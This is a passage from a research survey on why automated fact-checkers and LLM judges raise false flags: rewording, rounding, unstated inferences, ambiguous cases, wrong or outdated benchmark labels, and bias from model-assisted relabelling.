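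Requiring a rewording to be equivalent to the original claim is stricter than necessary for finding false flags. A rewording of a supported claim is still correct if the original entails it, even if the rewording is vaguer. Any source that supports "20% better" also supports "approximately 20% better", so a flag on the vaguer version would be false, although the two are not equivalent.

Models also change their verdicts when the input stays the same. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, allow for this by giving a judge the same item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. If a judge agreed with itself on 97% of items under identical wording and 94% under different wording, rewording would account for only three points of disagreement. They do not interpret the difference when a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%, because rewording can do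 little to make a very erratic judge less consistent. Their study reworded the instruction, not the text being checked, but a test that rewords the text needs the same baseline. Wu and colleagues report flip rates without this baseline, though taking ten runs reduces the noise.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence about negation. It tested GPT-5.4, a recent general model, on logically equivalent versions of the same questions. Without worked examples, the model's consistency was 50% for nested negations, compared with 86% for propositional logic. Reasoning helped with the negations. The questions had fixed answers such as yes or no, so the result suggests a cause of false flags but doesn't measure their rate.

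### Rounding and changed thresholds

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested rounding on numerical claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. They rewrote true claims by spelling out numbers in words, rounding them ("1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars") or giving a range ("25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent"). They also made false approximations by first changing the numbers by 40% or 50%. The models judged each claim against the fact-checkers' evidence, without worked examples.

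| Model | True claims rejected: original | In words | Rounded | As a range | False approximations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 23% | 25% | 27% | 94% |
| o3 | 24% | 23% | 25% | 22% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 20% | 31% | 45% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 7% | 19% | 20% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 28% | 28% | 32% | 38% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 17% | 20% | 39% | 56% | 95% |

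Rounding made almost no difference to GPT-5 and o3, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning rejected more than twice as many true claims when they were rounded. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged few rounded claims, partly because it was lenient, and it also accepted about a third of the false approximations.

The columns aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers had 260 original true claims but could round only 170 and turn only 188 into ranges. Ranges can also be misleading without being false. A team that finished third did come "between second and fourth", but a reader would wonder why the writer was being vague.

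Showing the models examples of falsely altered numbers made them stricter. One model dismissed the difference between a claimed $330,000 and a documented $300,000 as minor, but treated it as a significant mismatch after seeing such examples. The examples also caused more false flags. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning accepted 72% of the unaltered true claims without the examples and 63% with them.

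Rounding doesn't always cause false flags, and it can hide real errors. *FinVerBench* (2026) planted errors in financial statements and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to find them. The model raised no false flags whether or not the figures were rounded, but it found 100% of the errors with unrounded figures and 79% with rounded ones. The planted errors left conspicuous decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise given in whole millions, and rounding removed these clues.

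A checker needs a rule for how exact a number must be, and a rule that is too strict rejects too many good numbers. The prompt in *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) tells the checker to be lenient about rounding, but also to give only half marks to an answer with "minor rounding discrepancies". *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that ordinary program code compare each number with the official figure under a stated rule. A drug dose might have to match exactly, and a growth rate to one decimal place. A looser rule allows a set margin if the text includes a word such as "about".

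One of the rules accepts a displayed value $\hat v$ for an official value $v^*$ if both round to the same number at $d$ decimal places:

$$\text{round}_d(\hat v)=\text{round}_d(v^*)$$

The Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. With $d=0$, the rule accepts "6%", which is reasonable. But it also accepts "6.4%", because 6.4 rounds to 6 too. A safer rule would round only the official figure, to the number of decimals shown in the text, and require an exact match.

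A checker cannot separate harmless rounding from a changed threshold by the size of the difference alone. In the heating grant notice, rounding 2,052 households to "about 2,000" changes the number by 2.5%, and rounding the income limit from £15,400 to "about £15,000" changes it by 2.6%. A checker that allows a 3% margin passes both, and one that requires exact figures flags both.

Only the change to the limit is an error. A household with an income of £15,200 qualifies under the notice, but would conclude from the rounded version that it probably doesn't. Nobody's eligibility depends on whether 2,052 or about 2,000 households received the grant. The checker therefore has to work out what each number is used for and whether rounding it would change the answer in any real case. Changing "below £15,400" to "up to £15,400" is also an error, even though the number is the same, because a household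 with exactly £15,400 would now qualify.

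## Facts that follow from the source but are not stated in it

A claim can follow from a source that doesn't state it, even in different words. Suppose an encyclopedia entry gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The entry doesn't give his age at the release, but it follows from the dates that he was 25. A checker that flags the age as unsupported has missed this deduction. Missed deductions are one of the two most common kinds of false flag in the FINAL benchmark.

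The example comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Harrison's age is an easy case. In harder cases, whether the source supports a statement depends on how much a reader may infer, and researchers set different limits on that.

### What a reader may infer

In linguistics, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Researchers who test language software use a looser definition. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints the annotators' instructions from three early contests on recognising entailment. In the second, a text entailed a statement if a person reading it would typically infer that the statement was "most likely true". For instance, a text saying that a man's office is in Century City entails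 that he works in Century City, although he could in theory never go there.

The instructions also let annotators use common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's president is a citizen of that country. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes such knowledge as essential to the task, because the task's definition depends on what a typical person would infer.

Common knowledge may connect a source to a claim, but it can't replace the source. One contest item describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany and asks whether it follows that he is a Wimbledon champion. He is, and many people know it, but the correct label is "not entailed" because nothing in the text bears on the title. With $K$ for common knowledge, this gives two conditions for a source $R$ and a claim $c$:

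$$R\cup K\models c \quad\text{and}\quad K\not\models c$$

A claim follows from the source only if the source and common knowledge together support it and common knowledge alone does not. Harrison's age meets both conditions. Becker's title is a true addition because common knowledge alone supports it.

Rashkin and colleagues call their standard "attributable to identified sources". A claim meets it if a typical hearer would agree with the statement "According to the source, [claim]". The definition permits arithmetic and reasoning across several passages, and it does not specify how confident the hearer must be. In their study, however, the researchers told annotators to apply the test strictly, to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and to reject claims that were misleadingly worded or lacked important context.

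Even the strict linguistic definition of entailment covers some unstated facts. If one company sold 3,000 more computers than another, and the other sold exactly 2,500, then the first must have sold 5,500. A checker that requires every fact to be stated explicitly therefore applies a stricter rule than linguists do.

### Inferences that checkers miss

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a checker has to recognise that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. The context suggests that "United" is Manchester United, but the checker has to know the nickname already. The model in the example made the connection and accepted the statement. Someone who doesn't follow football might miss the connection and flag a correct statement as an error.

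People can disagree about whether a document supports an answer because of a missing first name. Two of the researchers on the attribution study judged 50 chatbot answers that trained annotators had also judged. Most of the disagreements about support between the researchers and the annotators involved a person whose name took different forms in the answer and the document. One answer named John Mayer as the founder of a charity fund, while the document's sentence about the fund had only "Mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers rejected it, which seems too strict because the document's next sentence mentions that the charity auctions "John Mayer items".

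**Arithmetic.** Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can add these to get 558 minutes for the trilogy, but must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

A checker can also attempt the calculation and get it wrong. Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the results of a small malaria vaccine trial, in which 5 of 14 vaccinated people and all 6 people on a placebo became infected. The claim was that the infection rates differed by 0.643, which is correct ($1-5/14$). GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated people, calculated 0.615 and rejected the claim.

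A checker that accepted every plausible total would miss some errors. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) includes a summary that says three carmakers plan to cut a combined 300,000 jobs. The source gives 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, so the total should be 100,000. Neither total appears in the source, so a checker can only tell which is correct by adding up the figures.

A checker that compares a claim with one passage at a time may flag a correct claim because its support is spread across distant sentences. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the example of a claim that customers find a restaurant's food subpar. One review calls the food "horrible" and another complains about the broth. The claim is about customers in general, so it takes both reviews to support it.

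Small checkers are especially weak at combining facts. Seo and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, which had nine worked examples in its prompt. MiniCheck's combined score for accepting good claims and rejecting bad ones was 3 to 4 points lower than o1's on a mixed group of 11 datasets. The gap was at least 10 points on a dataset that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and at least 15 on one with complex material such as financial tables.

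Rao and Callison-Burch also describe a claim that follows from its source only with everyday knowledge. The document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and the claim gives it as 100°C. MiniCheck rejected the claim. A much smaller model that wrote out its reasoning converted the temperature and accepted the claim, although its reasoning also included the false statement that 100°C equals 100°F.

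### Context lost when a text is split into claims

Splitting an answer into atomic claims can remove words that an inference needs. Seo and colleagues found the statement "This is not considered overpopulation" in existing test sets. Without the preceding text, nobody can tell what "this" refers to, so no source can support the statement. Other examples are "Employees have 52 days to accept" and "The band will be inducted anyway".

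Seo and colleagues used a language model to remove statements like these, along with opinions and fragments. It discarded about 42% of the examples, and between 6 and 85 of the 100 statements sampled from each dataset. These figures overstate how many examples needed removing, because the researchers set the filter to discard anything doubtful.

Replacing a pronoun with a name doesn't always restore a sentence's meaning. Suppose a chatbot is asked how old George Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out and replies, "He was 25 years old." Changing "he" to "George Harrison" gives "George Harrison was 25 years old", which still lacks a date. A checker that compares this with the encyclopedia entry, which gives his age at death as 58, may flag the age as an error.

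Rashkin and colleagues require a full rewrite, called an explicature, that a reader can understand without the conversation and that is true under the same conditions as the original sentence. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". They write it as $E(c,s)$, where $s$ is the original sentence and $c$ is now its context, and apply the "according to" test to it. If the meaning is unclear, the sentence has no explicature and fails before anyone looks for support. In their study, annotators judged whether they understood an output before they saw the source, because people who have the source tend to fill in gaps without noticing.

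The checker that Wang and colleagues built includes a similar step. Before checking, a model uses the question and the rest of the answer to replace words such as "this", "it" and "they" with what they refer to. That should prevent many false flags, but it can also cause one if the model replaces "he" with the wrong person's name, because the checker will then correctly reject a claim that the writer never made.

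*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting statements into separate claims as mixed. Splitting can improve accuracy, but it also adds noise and can make verification harder. None of the surveyed work gives a condition that guarantees the separate claims are true whenever the original statement is. Even a split that preserves truth can lose what the original implied.

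Checking a text as a whole can also catch errors that checking each sentence separately would miss. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge complete summaries because sentences that are each supported by the source can still mislead together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

### Overcautious checkers

Rao and Callison-Burch use the term "overcautiousness" for rejecting a claim unless the source explicitly supports every part of it. They trained a small checker on reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, tested it on three kinds of claim and sorted its mistakes by cause. On scientific claims, overcautiousness was the most common cause, at 41.4% of errors, followed by confusion over negation or time, at 32.8%. On mathematical claims, failed calculations caused 43.2% of errors, overcautiousness 25.0%, and failure to combine information from several sentences 22.7%.

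For general claims, the most common mistake was instead to accept a claim because it shared words with the source, which leads to missed errors rather than false flags.

These percentages are weak evidence about the checkers of late 2026, because the model had only 1 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, and did little better than chance on mathematical claims. The percentages are also shares of all its errors, so they don't measure how often it flagged a correct statement.

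The category may include some justified rejections. Its definition covers claims with "most" of their parts supported, but a claim with even one unsupported part is not faithful to the source. In the researchers' example, the claim is that the 1,000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map certain rare genetic variants. The model rejected it because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. That rejection is defensible if the document never identifies the project, but the reason is a poor one if the document is clearly about the project, since the number is part of its name.

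Larger systems can be overcautious too. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 33 claims for which their checker returned "not enough information" even though it had all the evidence needed for a definite verdict. In four cases, all real-world claims, it had missed an arithmetic or evaluative step. Only the true claims among them would count as false flags. The checker's strict rules about evidence also prevented more correct verdicts on real-world claims than they produced, because the right verdict on such claims often depends on an inference.

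### Cases that annotators could not settle

Some inferences are so uncertain that careful people can't decide whether a model is right to flag them. When building FINAL, Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, then judged each suggestion themselves. They removed 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether the model was right.

In one case, the summary said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield "left" the International Space Station, while the source said only that "the time came for his departure", which could mean that he had already gone or was about to go. In another, the summary called an accident "serious", and the source said that the injured "required hospitalization".

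The two cases need different remedies. A later report could settle whether Hadfield had left. Further facts about the accident might not settle whether it was serious, because people use "serious" differently. A checker would need a definition, for example that an accident is serious if a hospital admits anyone injured in it.

Removing ambiguous cases makes a benchmark more reliable but less like ordinary use. The early entailment contests similarly told annotators to avoid vague examples. Seo and colleagues instead kept the 159 ambiguous cases they found and sorted them by the main cause of doubt. The table leaves out a few that fitted no category.

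| Cause of doubt | Share of cases | What the source contains | What the claim adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect context | 38% | A fashion photographer called Richardson | His first name is Terry. |
| Wording | 30% | A company's comment on its tweet: "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." | The company apologised. |
| Outside knowledge | 20% | The phonetic symbol ɲ in a list of a language's consonants | The language has the Spanish ñ. |
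| Numerical precision | 10% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is "around 198 pounds". |

The models in these examples accepted all four claims, but some of the claims are more doubtful than others. A weight of 197.9 pounds is around 198, so flagging that claim would be a mistake. The claim about the company's comment is much less clear, because saying that no offence was meant is not quite the same as apologizing.

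### Strict and permissive readings

Seo and colleagues gave models the ambiguous cases with two prompts. Under the permissive prompt, models had to accept a claim that the document strongly implied, even if the document did not state it. Under the strict prompt, they had to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document, and they could not use outside information. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted, first with the permissive prompt and then with the strict one.

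| Model | Outside knowledge | Wording | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84% → 53% | 81% → 55% | 87% → 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% → 38% | 51% → 32% | 58% → 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% → 72% | 87% → 64% | 85% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% → 81% | 83% → 74% | 80% → 83% |

The cases have no agreed answer, so higher figures aren't better or worse. The strict prompt also included nine worked examples, so its rules may not explain the whole difference. Claude accepted roughly as many claims under the permissive prompt as o1 did under the strict one, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the prompt.

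*TriQua* (2026) goes further by prompting the checker to use "external common sense" to fill minor gaps in the evidence. Tang and colleagues had human annotators accept anything "stated or implied by the document".

A strict reading suits texts whose exact words have consequences, such as minutes, contracts and medical records. Seo and colleagues describe a council meeting whose transcript ends with "motion carries". The summary described the vote as unanimous, and o3-mini accepted this because nobody objected in the transcript. But a motion can carry by a single vote, and a false record of unanimity could matter to a councillor who voted against the motion.

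A permissive reading is usually better for someone who wants the gist of a news story, because flags on obvious inferences waste that reader's time and make important flags easier to ignore. But it risks making models even more likely to accept true additions.

The next table applies both readings to examples from this section. Here the strict reading includes only what the text itself makes certain, and the permissive reading also includes what a typical informed reader would find very likely.

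| Source | Claim | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's birth date and the album's release date | He was 25 at the release. | Accept | Accept |
| "United" in a football report | The club is the "Red Devils". | Flag | Accept |
| "The time came for his departure" | Hadfield left. | Flag | Probably accept |
| The injured "required hospitalization" | The accident was serious. | Flag | Probably accept |
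| "Motion carries" | The vote was unanimous. | Flag | Flag |
| Becker is a former tennis professional | He is a Wimbledon champion. | Flag | Flag |

A flag on Harrison's age is wrong under both readings, while flags on the unanimous vote and Becker's title are correct under both. For the other three claims, whether a flag is wrong depends on the reading.

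## False positives created by the human labels

Researchers count a flag as false when it disagrees with the gold label, so a wrong label can turn a correct flag into a false positive. The annotators may have missed the error or entered the wrong verdict. They may also have had to choose one label for an ambiguous case, or answered a different question than the checker did.

In one example, a summary says that Martin Durrant won his first BDO world title by beating "Australia's Scott Noppert". The source gives neither the name BDO nor Noppert's nationality. The annotator's note mentioned the BDO title and ended with "etc.", so nobody recorded the nationality as an error. A checker that correctly flagged "Australia's" would therefore have scored lower on precision.

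### Errors that the annotators missed

The Noppert summary comes from DeFacto, the older dataset that Peisakhovsky and colleagues corrected to make the FINAL benchmark. DeFacto was built to study how human feedback helps models revise summaries. An incomplete list of errors is good enough for that, because fixing any one of them improves the summary, but a test of checkers needs a complete list.

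The researchers took 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, whose annotators had labelled 1,150 inconsistent and 500 consistent. They rewrote the annotators' notes so that each described a single error, and dropped 64 summaries that were almost entirely invented. Some notes wrongly marked correct statements as errors. One annotator objected to "the past decade" in a summary about school closures in Wales, although the article covered the ten school years from 2006–07 to 2015–16. In a sample of 655 recorded errors, 21 were correct statements wrongly marked in this way.

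The researchers then reviewed the further errors that GPT-4o had suggested. They used a model because they doubted that more human reviewers would find much in a dataset that people had already annotated. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 "consistent" summaries were found to contain errors. After the researchers also removed the cases they couldn't decide, only 284 of the 500 remained as error-free examples.

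A checker that found all 2,131 errors and flagged nothing else would have had a precision of at most 76% against the earlier labels, because they missed at least 504 of those errors.

The corrected labels aren't perfect either. Two people independently reviewed GPT-4o's suggestions for 150 summaries and agreed on 88% of them (kappa 0.73), but only one person reviewed the suggestions for each of the other summaries. Any error that both the original annotators and GPT-4o missed is still unlabelled, so a few of the flags counted as false on FINAL may be correct.

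### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks. Each statement came with a document, and about half were labelled as supported by it. Checking one statement took a person about four minutes, so the researchers used models to find suspicious labels.

Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every statement and explained their verdicts. At least one of them disagreed with the human label on 40% of the statements. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether each dissenting explanation covered the whole statement, matched the model's verdict and was soundly reasoned. People then read the 344 statements with dissenting explanations that passed all three checks.

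Two researchers read each of these and answered two questions: whether the model's reasoning was correct, and whether anything about the case was debatable.

| Outcome | Statements | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The case was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

When a model contradicted a label and gave a convincing explanation, it was clearly wrong only one time in five. That figure covers only about half of all disagreements, because checks on the explanations had already removed the rest. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that the more confident models were when they disagreed with a label, the more often the label was wrong.

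The previous section sorts the ambiguous cases by cause of doubt. The two readers at first agreed on only 52.4% of the statements. The researchers then reviewed many of the disagreements to separate real ambiguity from slips.

Together, the wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of the 1,749 statements. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the statements before the audit.

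### Supported statements labelled as unsupported

The audit also shows how often annotators flag correct statements as errors. The table gives the number of statements under each label before and after the corrections for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 → 62 | 47 → 21 |
| ExpertQA | 50 → 57 | 50 → 29 |
| ClaimVerify | 50 → 57 | 50 → 35 |
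| TofuEval, media interviews | 50 → 56 | 50 → 31 |
| SciFact | 45 → 42 | 45 → 47 |

Removing ambiguous cases can only lower these counts, so if the number of supported statements rose, the annotators must have marked some supported statements as unsupported. Over all 14 benchmarks, the number rose by 21. Since there were 117 corrections in total, at least 69 must have changed a label from "unsupported" to "supported", and at most 48 changed one in the other direction.

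If a label wrongly marks a statement as supported, a correct flag counts as a false positive. If a label wrongly marks a statement as unsupported, a checker that makes the same mistake gets credit for finding an error, and one that correctly accepts the statement loses recall. In this audit, wrong labels therefore hid more false flags than they created.

The audit may exaggerate that imbalance. The four models were given the permissive prompt from the previous section, so they were more likely to dispute an "unsupported" label than a "supported" one.

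### How the corrections changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues compared models by macro F1. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for supported statements and the F1 for unsupported ones. The table shows the five highest-ranked models, with ranks in brackets. The two R1 models are open models trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

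| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels, ambiguous cases removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |

MiniCheck, the small specialised checker, went from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind. Its exact rank means little, because only half a point separates fourth place from fifth.

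Some of the change comes from how the researchers selected the cases they removed. On the ambiguous cases alone, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, compared with 13.5 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 30.9 for MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways. But a case could enter this group only if one of the four models had contradicted its label, so any model that reasons as they do will contradict most of these labels too. Removing the cases was therefore bound to help o1 more than MiniCheck, regardless of which is the better checker.

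Still, the ambiguous cases seem to be harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear cases but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, and that comparison doesn't depend on the labels.

### Labels for a different question

An accurate label can still be the wrong one for scoring a checker. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied whether models judge their own answers leniently. For each of 300 questions, they had a language model change one fact in the passages that answered it. In one case, the original passages reported that attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US rose by 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season, and the model changed the figure to 35%.

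GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed. The judge should have flagged any answer that gave the figure as 35%.

GPT-5.4 produced the gold labels in a separate step. This time it was told about the change and recorded whether each answer adopted the planted false claim. A flag on an answer that avoided the planted claim counted as a false positive. In the main analysis, which used the 275 questions whose alterations passed every quality check, the judges raised 1,139 correct flags and 209 apparent false positives, a precision of 84%.

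The judges were told to flag any factual error, and an answer can avoid the planted claim while making a different mistake. One question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the US financial regulator, had affected the reporting of leases. The answer avoided the planted claim but credited the SEC with the effects of a lease accounting rule called ASC 842, which the source attributes to a different body, the FASB. Grok flagged the mistake, but the flag counted as a false positive under the automatic labels.

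A reviewer read 25 of the apparent false positives and found no genuine false alarms. In 22, the judge had found another real error. In two, the label was wrong because the answer had adopted the planted claim. The remaining case was unclear.

The design of the experiment probably caused many of these extra errors. Of the 209 apparent false positives, 176 were on responses that declined to answer or reported conflicting evidence. One response reported conflicting passages about whether National Dog Month promotes or discourages dog adoption. The claim that it discourages adoption was planted, so the conflict presumably came from the alteration. A judge that sees only the original passages can rightly flag a reported conflict that isn't in them. In 42 verdicts on responses that gave the original fact instead of the altered one, the judges never flagged the response.

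The result of 0 in 25 is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a share $p$ of all apparent false positives were genuine false alarms, a random sample of 25 would contain none with probability $(1-p)^{25}$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 11%, so the sample can't rule out shares below that. (Selvam and Ghosh give the limit as about 12%, from the rule of thumb $3/n$.)

The sample also wasn't random. Responses that declined to answer accounted for 130 of the 209 apparent false positives but only 8 of the 25 that the reviewer read. The only reviewer applied a strict standard for what counted as supported by the source. The review shows that the labels were unsuitable for measuring false positives, but not how often the judges raise false alarms.

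Valjakka and colleagues used human labels that recorded factual correctness, so a similar mismatch explains many of the "false positives" they counted under the faithfulness prompt.

### Reference answers that have gone out of date

Some labels are right when annotators write them but become wrong later. SelfAware, a question-answering dataset from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. A checker that flags "China" as an error is now right, but the flag counts as a false positive when scored against this reference answer. The same reference answer makes "India" count as an error.

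Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, identified the questions with changeable answers in five datasets, then searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. In the table, the third column is the product of the first two. The last column gives the share of changeable questions for which GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference answer was old.

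| Dataset | Questions whose answers can change | Share of these out of date | Share of all questions out of date | Current answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% | 24% |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% | 22% |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% | 23% |

These figures are rough. When people checked 105 of the answers found on the web, they judged about one in ten inaccurate. The figures for BoolQ contradict each other. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 78% of BoolQ's changeable questions. If 64% of the reference answers were out of date, GPT-4o-mini must have been marked wrong for giving the current answer on at least 42% of these questions, but the reported figure is 17%.

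Outdated answers therefore affect a small part of these datasets, probably less than a tenth even in the worst case. They would matter far more in a benchmark about current office-holders or sports records.

Labels for factual correctness can become outdated, but labels for faithfulness don't, because an old passage still supports the same answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. When Qwen2.5-7B received the passage, its answers moved away from the current facts and towards the old reference answers. A checker should flag those answers if it tests for truth but accept them if it tests for faithfulness to the passage.

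### How wrong labels affect scores and training

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them on purpose. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers with reference texts of up to 94,000 characters. Long texts are difficult for people to check. After two rounds of training, single annotators were right about 77% of the time and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six votes on each sentence.

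They then made four damaged versions of the labels. In the first, they flipped 15% of the labels at random. In the second, they replaced 15% with votes from annotators who had disagreed with the majority. In the third, they replaced up to 15% using all the dissenting votes of a few chosen annotators. In the fourth, they replaced the human labels with a language model's verdicts, which were right for 74.9% of the answers.

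The next table shows F1 for the same checkers scored against each set. The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fine-tuned model is Mistral 7B trained on the clean labels.

| Labels used for scoring | Judge | Judge with three examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dissenting votes of chosen annotators | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Dissenting votes at random | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
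| Random flips | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A model's verdicts | – | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The effect of random flips is easy to predict for accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. If a checker's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is about

$$a' = a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

The first term covers correct verdicts on correctly labeled answers, and the second covers wrong verdicts that match wrong labels. For the judge, $a$ was 75% and $e$ was 15%, which gives 67%, compared with a measured figure of 66%.

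According to the formula, random label errors lower the measured accuracy of the best checkers the most. A checker with 95% accuracy would appear to have 81.5%, a loss of more than 13 points, while the judge should lose about 7. The errors also make checkers look more alike, because a true difference of 10 points between two of them shrinks to 7.

Real annotators don't make mistakes at random, and their dissenting votes lowered the scores less than random mistakes did. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree mainly on difficult answers. The checkers are often wrong on these too, so changing a label raises their scores about as often as it lowers them.

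Wrong training labels did less harm. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the damaged labels and tested it on clean ones, its F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Taking the judge's three examples from damaged labels made almost no difference. Chance could account for part of these small changes. F1 also can't show whether the trained model raised more false flags or missed more errors.

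### Surface cues that reveal the label

The term "annotation artefact" also commonly means a surface feature, such as length or negation, that lets a model guess the label without checking the statement. If the people who write false statements for a dataset often do so by adding "not", a model trained on that dataset can learn to flag statements that contain "not". Such a model will score well on test examples made the same way, but on ordinary text it will flag correct statements just because they contain "not".

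This is almost the reverse of the problem with wrong labels. The labels may all be correct, but the checker produces real false positives on new text, and the benchmark doesn't reveal them.

Chen and colleagues found signs of such cues in HaluEval, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers on request. They compared it with RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where models made the errors while trying to answer properly.

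| Dataset | F1 of the judge, no training | F1 of Mistral 7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| RAGTruth | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning gave a much larger advantage on HaluEval than on the other two datasets, which suggests Mistral learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes a deliberate mistake. If HaluEval's errors were just more obvious, the untrained judge should also have scored close to perfect. The amount of training data may explain some of the advantage, because HaluEval is much larger, with about 20,000 examples.

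The comparison doesn't identify the cue. Hiding the source and the question from the trained model would be a more direct test. If the model could still pick out the wrong answers, it would have to be using their wording or its own knowledge.

### Whether help from models favours those models

Models helped to correct the labels in both FINAL and the audit by Seo and colleagues, so the corrected benchmarks might favour those models or similar ones. Human reviewers made the final decisions, but they mostly saw only the labels that a model had flagged. If a label is wrong and none of these models flagged it, a model that gives the right verdict is still scored as wrong.

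Seo and colleagues left their four helpers out of the main ranking but published results for them. The table compares the helpers' average gain in macro F1 after the corrections with that of the eight other general models, all tested without worked examples.

| Group of statements | Helpers | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 11 AggreFact datasets | 8.1 points | 7.2 points |
| CoverBench | 7.3 points | 6.1 points |
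| Hover | 4.5 points | 4.4 points |

The models that helped with the corrections gained about one point more than the others in two of the three groups. The difference could be a small bias, or it could reflect ability, since the other models include weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. On the AggreFact datasets, o1 gained as much as the helpers did on average, although it had no part in the corrections.

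Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 5.4 points on the same datasets. Its lead over o3-mini, one of the helpers, shrank from 3.5 points to 0.1. Its lead over o1 also halved, so any bias seems to extend to models that reason like the helpers. Excluding only the helpers from a ranking would not remove that bias.

In FINAL, GPT-4o both suggested the missing errors and matched the models' flags with the gold descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a higher F1 with the step-by-step prompt, 0.67 against GPT-4o's 0.59. Any advantage these roles gave GPT-4o was too small to put it first, but it might have narrowed Claude's lead.

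The bias can be much stronger when a model's verdicts become the labels without human review. In the TRIVIA+ experiment, scoring against a model's verdicts raised the F1 of the judge with three examples from 0.69 to 0.93, although only 74.9% of those labels were correct. The plain judge had the same accuracy, and Chen and colleagues did not report its score against these labels, so the labels were probably the plain judge's own verdicts. In that case, the score of 0.93 mainly measures Claude's agreement with itself.

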